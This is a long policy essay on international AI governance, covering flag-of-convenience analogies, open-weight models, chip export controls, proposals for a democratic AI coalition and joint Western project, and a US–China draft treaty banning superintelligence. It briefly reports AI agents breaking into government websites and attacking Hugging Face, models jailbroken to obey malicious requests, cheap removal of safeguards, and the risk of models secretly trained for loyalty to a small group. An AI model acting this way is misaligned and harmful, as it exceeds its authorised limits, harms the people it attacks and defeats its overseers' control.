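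Liberia opened its shipping register to foreign owners in 1948, and within about twenty years the register had overtaken Britain's as the largest in the world. Today Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register nearly half of the world's shipping capacity. UN Trade and Development estimates that over 70% of capacity sails under the flag of a country other than the owner's. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define one. Governments negotiated a treaty in 1986 to settle the question, but it has never entered into force.

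Reflagging a ship is cheap because only the paperwork changes. If an agreement assigned AI developers to the country where they are incorporated, they could switch countries in much the same way. Moving a large data centre is far harder. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in 2025 that one using a gigawatt of power costs $50 billion to $60 billion, and its power supply may take years to build. A country with lenient rules would also need chips, and the United States can refuse to license their export. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in its database of large AI clusters and China about 15%, though the database covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total.

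These obstacles would slow a sudden departure more than a gradual one. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. Energy and capital explain that choice better than weak safety rules do, but a developer with a large site abroad has already paid much of the cost of moving its training there. American control over chips would then be a bigger obstacle to moving than the cost of construction.

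Port inspections suggest a remedy, since they give shipowners a reason to avoid flags with bad safety records. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have both earned places on the "white list" of the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, a group of mainly European port authorities that rates flags by their inspection results. Similarly, AI developers would have less reason to choose a lenient home country if large markets inspected models before admitting them.

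### Models that anyone can download

That remedy works poorly for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight model R1. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But people in Italy could still download the weights, and Microsoft and Amazon soon offered R1 on their own cloud services. Perplexity, another American company, published a version it had altered to remove Chinese censorship.

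DeepSeek is Chinese by incorporation and control, but China could not take its model back. The location of the original data centre no longer matters once copies run elsewhere. The European Commission could order companies in Europe to stop offering a model, but it could not recall a copy on somebody's own computer. The AI Act also exempts open-source models from some duties, including appointing a European representative, unless they pose systemic risk.

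It is harder to say who a model's developer is when another company has modified it. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less, so a company could do so without becoming a provider under this test.

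Governments can still regulate the cloud companies that host the largest open-weight models, since few people own enough chips to run one at full size. But that leaves out smaller models and private users, so the strongest control is to decide before publication whether a model can be released. Only a government with authority over the developer or its data centre can enforce that decision. If that government is too lenient, other countries can refuse a closed model access to their markets, but an open-weight model may become available everywhere once that one government permits its release.

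## Should allied democracies and their companies act as one bloc?

Countries that cannot prevent a foreign developer from releasing a model may be able to keep it from training one by denying it chips. Almost every advanced AI chip depends on companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Several writers therefore propose that these countries and other democracies form a coalition, keep a lead in chips and models, and share them with countries that adopt the coalition's safety rules.

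The main argument for acting as one bloc is that a large lead would give developers time to test their models. A developer two years ahead of a Chinese rival can spend six months testing a model, which would be difficult with a lead of only a few weeks. Democracies also find it easier to agree on rules with each other than with a government they suspect of cheating. Countries outside the coalition would have a reason to adopt its rules, because they would otherwise go without the best chips and models. Supporters also fear that a dictatorship with very capable AI could automate surveillance and policing, stop depending on obedient officials and become almost impossible to remove.

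### From the "entente" to 2028

In 2024, Amodei called this strategy an "entente", a term the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, also used. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) quotes the central passage and argues against it. Democracies would secure their supply chain, scale quickly and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use AI to gain military superiority and share its benefits with a growing circle of countries that supported them, until the remaining adversaries were better off accepting the same bargain. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead.

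Amodei's June 2026 essay on AI policy turned the idea into something closer to a membership agreement. Members would share chips freely, coordinate their safety rules, defend each other and reject AI-powered repression at home. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met these standards, and every member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would therefore control who gets chips but have no decision right over a member's training runs.

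Anthropic's paper *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible outcomes. In the first, the American government stops Chinese developers from getting around its chip controls and from copying American models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Chinese developers keep doing both, and their models trail by only a few months. China then adopts AI faster than America does, in its military as well as its economy, and sells cheap AI services around the world.

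Anthropic argues that a close race would also be less safe, because companies would rush releases and governments would hesitate to regulate. It reports that in 2025 only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety evaluations. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

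Those numbers are a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but they are little help in predicting how America would behave with a long lead. The paper has no scenario in which American developers get far ahead and keep racing each other. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) says more about what members would owe one another. They would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and keep dangerous capabilities from non-members. The countries that gained most from AI would have to help the others, for example with cash or cheap access to models. A member that broke the rules could lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe warns against sharing benefits in a form that a country could keep after leaving, such as a large stock of chips or a copy of a model's weights. He leaves open whether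 only democracies could join.

### Belfield's four institutions

The most detailed design is in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), which describes four institutions that each use access to chips as their main incentive.

The first is national regulation based on training compute. A developer would notify its government before any training run above a threshold, which in 2024 was typically 10^26 operations. As models became more dangerous, the developer would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually get permission to start the run and to release the model. The national regulator would hold these decision rights. A company that refused to cooperate could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier run.

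In September 2024, Belfield thought the United States had already begun to build this system. Four months later, President Trump revoked the executive order that contained the American reporting threshold, which removed much of the system's first stage in the country on which the rest of the design depends.

The second institution is an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA. It would write common safety standards, promote access to AI, and monitor companies and data centres to judge whether they met the standards. It might eventually inspect them itself, but national regulators would still decide whether a training run could start. The organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed would instead certify governments. Belfield expects the agency's members would probably be American allies, without China. At this stage, a country that stayed out would lose little beyond help with skills,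 computing and research.

A country that stayed out would lose much more under the third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement. Belfield models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars its parties from supplying nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless international safeguards apply. The chip agreement would similarly bar members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The exporting governments would enforce the agency's findings. A country they cut off could keep its old chips, but these would soon be too slow to compete at the frontier. The agreement would need the active participation of only the five main chip-producing countries.

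Later chips could give exporters finer control. One type would stop working unless it regularly received a new digital certificate. Another would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. Each party could veto the run, which is a much stronger power than refusing to sell chips.

The nuclear precedent suggests that exporters would make exceptions for friendly countries. India has nuclear weapons and has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology agreed, at American urging, to let it buy civilian nuclear supplies. A chip coalition would be tempted to do the same whenever a rich or strategically useful country failed an inspection.

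The United States has already tried to sort countries into groups on its own. The January 2025 rule that covered model weights also gave 18 allies nearly free access to advanced chips and capped sales to most other countries, including NATO members Poland and Portugal. The US government abandoned the rule before the caps took effect. An agreed standard and an outside agency would at least have given Poland a way to qualify.

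Belfield's fourth institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and their companies would pay for frontier training together. He estimated that by 2030 the largest training runs could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The partnership would start with one pilot run. If it went well, the remaining private and national projects could join, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership, which would prevent companies outside it from working at the frontier.

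Belfield considers having the partners decide by consensus, with one vote per country, or with votes weighted by contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. He expects none of these, because the project could deadlock or the United States could be outvoted. More likely, he writes, the United States would decide and would notify or consult the others, who could object or withdraw. Allied governments would control their own developers at the start of the four stages, but by the end they could have a right to be heard by the United States instead.

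### What chip controls have achieved

The American chip controls that began in October 2022 are the coalition's most important existing tool. An exporter needs a licence to send China a chip above a set performance level. The government calculates performance by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), just above the limit of 4,800.

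The original US export rule applied only to powerful chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia made versions that exchanged data more slowly and legally sold them to China until Washington tightened the rule in October 2023. DeepSeek says it used about 2,000 of these chips to train the model on which it built R1.

Controls on chipmaking equipment matter at least as much. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted more types of equipment. Without these machines, Chinese manufacturers struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers.

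Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans. The analysis found that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This supports the claim that China is far behind, but it doesn't show that China's industry has stopped growing. If Nvidia's output tripled between those years, Huawei's could fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's while still growing by 50%.

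The lead in models, which Amodei thinks is rarely more than a year, is much smaller than the lead in chips. Anthropic says this is because Chinese developers get around the controls. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which is legal because the law covers the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Chinese developers also train their models on answers they collect from American models through thousands of fake accounts, a practice known as distillation.

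If Anthropic is right, tighter enforcement would lengthen the lead. But its explanation also means that the controls have not yet produced as long a lead as the coalition wants.

Critics of the chip export controls think the controls help China's chip industry by giving it customers. In May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang called them a failure and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, but Huang's argument has a precedent. After the United States put commercial satellites under its arms export rules in 1999, a European manufacturer began selling satellites that China could launch on its own rockets, advertising them as free of American parts.

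Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on chips, through its Made in China 2025 programme and a national investment fund, years before the controls. It adds that Chinese AI executives say the chip shortage is their main problem, and that it is mainly officials and state media who call the controls futile. But executives who want to buy American chips have reason to stress the shortage, and officials who want the controls lifted have reason to call them futile.

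The two sides are partly describing different effects. A Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia is more likely to buy from Huawei, so the chip controls increase demand for Chinese chips. The equipment controls limit how many chips Huawei can supply. For now the limit on supply seems to outweigh the increase in demand, but that depends on how long China needs to develop its own chipmaking equipment. Equipment controls therefore deserve priority over controls on finished chips.

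The coalition also depends on Washington to keep the controls in place. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a far more powerful chip than the A100, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the revenue. An ally that had given up sales to China to preserve a common lead had no vote on that decision.

### One Western project or several?

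If chipmakers sold their best chips only to Belfield's partnership, the bloc's developers would in effect merge. Forethought's 2024 research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines whether such a merger would be a good idea. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

The safety argument for merging is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would no longer have a reason to race each other. Forethought accepts this but doubts the gain would be large. Regulation could also slow a race between separate companies, and rivalry has some benefits, since companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible. Pooling the West's chips might also lengthen its lead over China. But China could pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the Western project, for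 example by blockading Taiwan.

A merged project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to defend and more help from intelligence agencies. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of RAND's five security levels, and that only the top two were meant to stop hostile states. Forethought replies that a single project would attract more serious attacks and that the government could instead impose strict security on several companies. But having several developers weakens that reply, because a spy who wants a frontier model can choose the one with the worst protection.

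Forethought argues against a single Western project mainly because it would concentrate power. No Western rival would have the skill to notice if somebody trained the project's models to be secretly loyal to a small group. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models to others, and it would work more closely with the president than any one company does now. Its founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but a project with enormous power could later ignore them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that having several projects could ease much of this concern.

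Forethought concludes that merging is "probably net bad", but says it is very unsure. Belfield is more favourable to a joint project if several countries run it. He judges an allied project better than private and purely national ones on five of seven qualities, including safety and resistance to misuse, but the least feasible of the three. His main reason is that allies would have to know about each training run, so a president could not easily use the project for a secret attack or to undermine democracy.

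But under his plan the data centres would be in the United States, and Washington would make the decisions. Allies could threaten to leave while the project still needed their money and equipment, but their departure would matter much less once it had built a model powerful enough to worry them. Unless its partners had a formal veto, an allied project would not be much safer in this respect than an American one.

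Two other plans would avoid an early merger. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, prefers a collaboration that begins with a few companies and countries and grows steadily. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants several companies in several countries to reach similar levels so that none gains an overwhelming lead. His plan addresses the concern about power better, but it gives up the long lead that the entente was supposed to create.

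### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that neither side can win a race to AGI. In an arms race, he writes, the winner ends up better off than the loser, but in a "suicide race" both lose if either one finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because developers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. He expects that if the West speeds up, China will too, and both will neglect safety.

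Much of the disagreement is about how likely people are to lose control of AI. The winner's politics matter only if people are still in charge after the race. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control, they matter in nine cases out of ten, so it is very valuable for a democracy to lead a dictatorship. If the chance is 70%, they matter in only three cases out of ten, and slowing everyone down would do far more good than winning.

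Tegmark would have each country regulate AI as it regulates medicines and aircraft. Developers could sell any AI tool that met national safety standards, but they could not build AGI until they had shown quantitatively that people could control it. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest and later press other countries to do the same. This would require less trust than a treaty, but both governments would still have to fear losing control of AI more than falling behind. President Trump's rejection of a slowdown suggests that his government does not.

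The criticism fits Amodei's 2024 proposal better than his later ones. His June 2026 principles for the coalition do not include scaling quickly, and by September he wanted the industry to slow down. But the June principles do not require members to slow down, so a coalition could follow all of them and still run the race Tegmark describes.

Current Affairs, an American political magazine, objects to Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, citing the American government's own record. Amodei's June principles partly answer this objection because they would require members to limit their own use of AI for repression. But someone would have to tell the United States that it had broken the rule, and the FATF's leniency towards the country is a discouraging precedent.

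### What the allies could demand

The allies supply much of what the coalition needs, including Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Canadian and French electricity. Belfield thinks this gives them some power to insist on a place in an American project. If Washington refused, they could withhold supplies and start their own project. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering spending up to €100 billion on AI research. Belfield regards breaking away as a poor second choice, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China.

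His own model for the partnership, the F-35 fighter programme, provides evidence for both sides. In 2006 Britain, the largest foreign contributor, threatened to leave unless it received the technical information to operate its aircraft independently. It signed up later that year after Washington gave assurances. The United States expelled Turkey in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, although Turkey said it had already paid $1.4 billion towards the programme. Partners did best when they bargained before committing money, so allies should settle access and voting rights before they help to pay for a cluster.

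Washington needs the allies to enforce the rules as well. O'Keefe suggests that the coalition he proposes could at first resemble COCOM, through which Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. In the early 1980s, a Japanese company and a Norwegian one broke COCOM's rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. Their governments failed to stop the sales, which the Western allies discovered only afterwards. O'Keefe wants formal procedures to restrain the more powerful members. These would also give the smaller members a better reason to enforce the controls.

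European countries could also start their own group. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* recommends that countries such as France and Britain form an early coalition open to any willing member. This coalition would have fewer chips to offer than an American-led group, but its members would not start out bound by Washington's decisions.

### China's response, and what a lead is worth

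China has good reason to see a democratic coalition as hostile. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's June proposal as democracies "walling themselves off from autocracies". In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, and proposed a global cooperation organisation instead. Anthropic reports that when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking abilities, in April 2026, a Chinese security analyst wrote that the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". That reaction supports Tegmark's prediction that an American lead will make China try harder.

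China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, metals that chipmaking equipment needs, and extended them to some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. It suspended the new rules the next month, after Trump met President Xi Jinping. Belfield writes that a rival that cannot win can accept American dominance, make an agreement or use escalating threats. He thinks an allied project would frighten China less than an American one, because it would be difficult to secretly persuade several governments to join a surprise attack. But China would have more to fear from an allied project if that project had a larger lead, and the coalition's most important chip factories are in Taiwan, within easy reach of the Chinese military.

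Supporters of the coalition reply that a longer lead would leave time for caution and make China more willing to negotiate. Forethought agrees that a country further ahead could pause for longer, ideally after AI matches people but before it far exceeds them. But a government that joined the project to beat China might find it politically harder to stop, even with a larger lead.

The lead could also be shorter than it looks. If China stole a model's weights, it would have that model at once, however far behind its own developers were. But if Chinese developers rely on distilling American models as heavily as Anthropic claims, a pause in American releases would slow them too, and the lead would last longer than expected. Nobody can reliably measure either effect in advance. In July 1949, the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the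 Soviet Union tested one the following month.

A coalition that wants to use its lead for safety therefore needs to decide beforehand which findings would trigger a pause and how much of the lead it is willing to lose. Neither Anthropic's paper nor Belfield's design contains such a rule. The second of Amodei's three steps, which would limit how fast companies in democratic countries may advance, could provide one if their governments made it binding.

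## Should the United States and China decide first?

A coalition of democracies can slow AI development only while it stays ahead of China. Some writers therefore propose that the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, reach an agreement first and bring in other countries later.

The United States and China can negotiate faster than 190 governments, and change the rules faster when the technology changes, because they have far fewer interests to reconcile. An agreement on frontier training also cannot work without both of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also paused but no other country did, a developer elsewhere would probably catch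 up in a couple of years. The two countries could therefore start an agreement themselves, but others would need to join before long.

The history of nuclear testing gives some support to this order. In July 1963, after years of stalled talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. More than a hundred countries later joined. In the 1990s a much larger conference negotiated a treaty banning all tests, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and thirty years later several still have not. The quick agreement of 1963 had a drawback, though, because France and China rejected it, and China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

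### A council of two

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence. Their draft, published in November 2025, would stop its development worldwide, possibly for decades. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Officials would presume that anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission was trying to build it, and would not have to prove it.

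The draft aims for worldwide membership but puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its only initial members. They would set policy and the budget, approve special inspections and appoint the head of a technical body that would run the system day to day. Every new Council decision would need both countries' consent, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. They could later admit other members, probably countries with great power or influence over the AI supply chain. Until then, they could invite other governments to debate but not to vote.

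This Council is more like a UN Security Council with only two members, both permanent, than like the board of the IAEA. Scher and colleagues compare it to the IAEA's board, but the resemblance is slight. That board has 35 members and usually decides by majority, so no country has a veto.

The double veto would prevent either country from loosening the ban alone, but it would also make the ban hard to tighten. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, so a fixed limit would allow better models each year. A government that regretted the agreement could therefore weaken it by refusing to lower the limit. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

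### The limits on training

The draft would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 operations, a level at which Trager and colleagues would only have required a licence. DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations, would have exceeded the limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval, and smaller ones would not. The limits apply to each training run, so the countries would not have to divide a total between them. Nobody can recall models that developers have already published, so the draft would ban anyone from using more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

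A rule about chips backs up these limits. Every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s working at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. An undeclared cluster of that size could therefore reach the lower limit of 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24.

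This only works if training methods don't improve much, so the draft also restricts research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. At the rate of progress they cite, one more year of research would reduce the computing power needed to train a model as good as V3 to the legal limit.

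Research is also much harder to police than computing, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of. But they think millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

### How each side would check the other

Any run above 10^22 operations in a member country would need prior written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. They would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list. Each member would have 120 days to move its larger chip clusters into declared facilities, and would then update a register of them at least every 90 days. The technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing.

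Both governments would also keep spying on each other, and each would promise not to obstruct the other's satellite surveillance and similar methods. They could interview AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum in other member countries.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a partial precedent for verification between rival powers. It let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh or sometimes x-ray the vehicles that came out. This was useful because missiles had to leave through the gates, whereas a model's weights can be sent out over a network. Power use and network traffic give some clues from outside, but a reliable check would need inspectors inside the data centre or controls built into the chips. Scher and colleagues think chip controls able to withstand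 a hostile state would take another two to five years to develop.

Trager and colleagues designed their firewall to keep a rival's inspectors from reading training code. A ban makes such inspections less risky, because if nobody may train at the frontier and every approved run uses listed techniques, inspectors will see fewer secrets worth stealing. An agreement that let both countries keep advancing under safety rules would expose far more valuable secrets. Even under a ban, the data centres would still hold the weights of existing frontier models, and Scher and colleagues count leaks among the drawbacks of their plan.

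Hidden chips are another difficulty. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. For suspicious sites, the draft provides challenge inspections, which give the host country 24 hours to let inspectors in. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. The draft instead requires every member of its Executive Council to agree, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one in America. A refusal would look like evidence of cheating, but an agreement between countries that distrust each other should not let a suspected country block its own inspection.

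### What would other countries and companies have left?

Other members would have to enforce the same limits, create an agency to police research and get approval before moving AI chips. In return, they could normally buy AI chips from one another and would not pay towards the regular budget, which the Council's members would fund. They would need the Council's consent each time they bought chipmaking equipment.

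A country that stayed outside would normally be unable to buy either. Its companies could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too. If there was credible evidence that any country was about to develop superintelligence, a member could sabotage the project, seize the chips or attack the data centres. The draft calls these "protective actions" and treats them as a last resort, but a member could take them without a vote of the Council. In practice, only powerful countries could do so. Scher and colleagues justify these actions by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns an "armed attack", which on any ordinary reading does not include a training run.

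Taiwan, with its chip factories, would need its own arrangement because China regards it as Chinese territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without being a recognised party, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Companies would have duties under the draft but no vote. They could keep their data centres, sell access to models they had already trained and train small models without permission. They could also build specialised tools, for example for medicine or self-driving cars, and the technical body could exempt some of these from the limits. But companies would no longer decide whether to start a frontier training run, and the technical body could pause an approved run if the model showed worrying abilities. The chief executives' proposals would let their companies keep advancing at the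 frontier, only more slowly, whereas under the draft a company like OpenAI would mainly run old models.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist, so they propose to build it in stages, beginning with transparency and other steps to increase confidence. Official talks are still at about that first stage.

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, with little result. Singer (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Writing before President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Singer thought productive talks had become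 more likely because China had begun to invest more in AI safety. For example, Shanghai AI Lab had tested models for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder described its results as similar to his own company's. Singer recommended narrow talks about how to test models.

The outcomes of the summits in Beijing in May and Washington in September included an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) records. The White House nevertheless said both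 leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas Scher and colleagues use it for a kind of AI that does not yet exist. For now the disagreement is mostly about branding, but if a future agreement limited superintelligence, the United States and China would first have to agree on which models the limit covered.

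Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House had promised the dialogue would meet by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

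Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, though he also described the agreement as covering only "major" military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, reporting that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If Bessent's account is right, the agreement goes further than the one President Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

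In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The governments had yet to settle how the incident channel would work, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. These commitments cover communication, testing methods and military use, but none of them limits training runs.

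Companies have had no formal part in these agreements. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, attended the Beijing and Washington summits, but Nvidia's main interest in China is selling chips. Singer wanted the American government to consult frontier developers so that its negotiators would not accidentally reveal trade secrets or sensitive information. The developers would then be advisers, and he warned that they would have their own interests.

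### Could either side accept the other's terms?

In the essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, which predates the 2026 summits, Leicht argues that neither power has an incentive to offer terms the other could accept. If Washington wanted to change how American companies develop AI, it could pass a law without asking Beijing for anything. Verification would require both governments to open up models and chip supplies that they increasingly guard as strategic assets. Leicht accepts that researchers have made verification more feasible, but doubts that such suspicious governments would trust it.

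He also thinks treaties are too slow. By the time diplomats finish one, their leaders may have changed their minds about whether AI is mainly a matter of consumer protection, jobs or national security. The EU's AI Act almost failed because it began as technical legislation and became politically important during the negotiations.

Leicht's point about domestic law is the weakest part of his case. An American law can restrain OpenAI but not DeepSeek, and American officials give fear of Chinese competition as one of their main reasons for not restraining OpenAI. A government that holds back for that reason does need some assurance from China.

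Chips are a more serious obstacle. The draft would let China buy monitored AI chips much more freely, which would give Beijing much of what it wanted in Geneva. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries, AsiaOne reports. Even Singer, who supports talks, would reject any deal that exchanged chips for safety promises. Scher and colleagues are asking Washington to give up its lead and much of the policy that protects it in return for Chinese restraint, which Beijing could stop inspectors from verifying.

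The best reply to Leicht is that in 2026 both governments gained reasons to fear AI that no rival had aimed at them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and broke into websites belonging to the American and Australian governments. Bessent says that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Chinese researchers now test for extreme risks, and Xi himself has raised the danger of losing human control. Unlike in an ordinary arms race, each side has reason to fear losing control of its own systems as well as being attacked with the other's, and neither can remove the danger from the other's systems by itself. That gives the two governments a common interest that Leicht underestimates.

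So far, however, they have acted on that interest much as Leicht would expect. He predicts that leaders will make narrow agreements quickly after a scare, and the incident channel fits that description. Neither government has concluded from the incidents that it should stop frontier training. Bessent treats Chinese models as a reason for American developers to keep their lead. On the day he met Xi, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

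Leicht recommends that diplomats prepare short proposals in advance, which leaders could adopt separately at a crisis meeting. He warns that rushed agreements can go badly wrong, and that even the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, his best example of a narrow agreement, did not last. Scher and colleagues also want a text ready in advance, and they expect different parts of their draft to end up in different agreements. Washington and Beijing could, for example, adopt the register of large chip clusters without the ban on research. A register alone would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model, but it would make a later limit much quicker to enforce.

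### The countries without a vote

OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website, yet Australia would have no vote on the rules for training such agents if the United States and China decided alone. An effective ban might still benefit Australia by reducing a risk it cannot control. But the two countries would also decide how long Australians waited for better AI and whether Australia could ever have its own frontier developer.

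The United States and China could also write the rules to suit themselves. The draft lets the technical body exempt some projects from the limits, including runs above 10^24 operations, subject only to a veto by the Executive Council. If the two governments each wanted an exemption for a favoured project, they could agree to both, and no other country could stop them. The French company Mistral would need the approval of an American and a Chinese inspector to train a medium-sized model in France.

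The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that a text written by two powers can win wide support. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967. Other countries then secured an initial term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one, as well as a commitment to negotiate on disarmament. Almost every country eventually joined, but France and China stayed out until 1992, and India refused, calling the treaty discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Scher and colleagues could not accept similar holdouts from an AI agreement, because they believe a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

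China may find a council of two awkward as well. In July, Xi said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", The Daily Jagran reports. He has offered to help developing countries with AI and proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. He would have trouble explaining to those countries why they had no vote. The draft would also prevent Chinese developers from training more capable open models for them.

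The United Nations gives every country a voice, but little power over AI developers. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first two meetings of the dialogue scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can assess evidence and countries can discuss it at the dialogue, but neither body can order a company to stop training. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States has more frontier developers than any other country, and the Assembly cannot regulate them.

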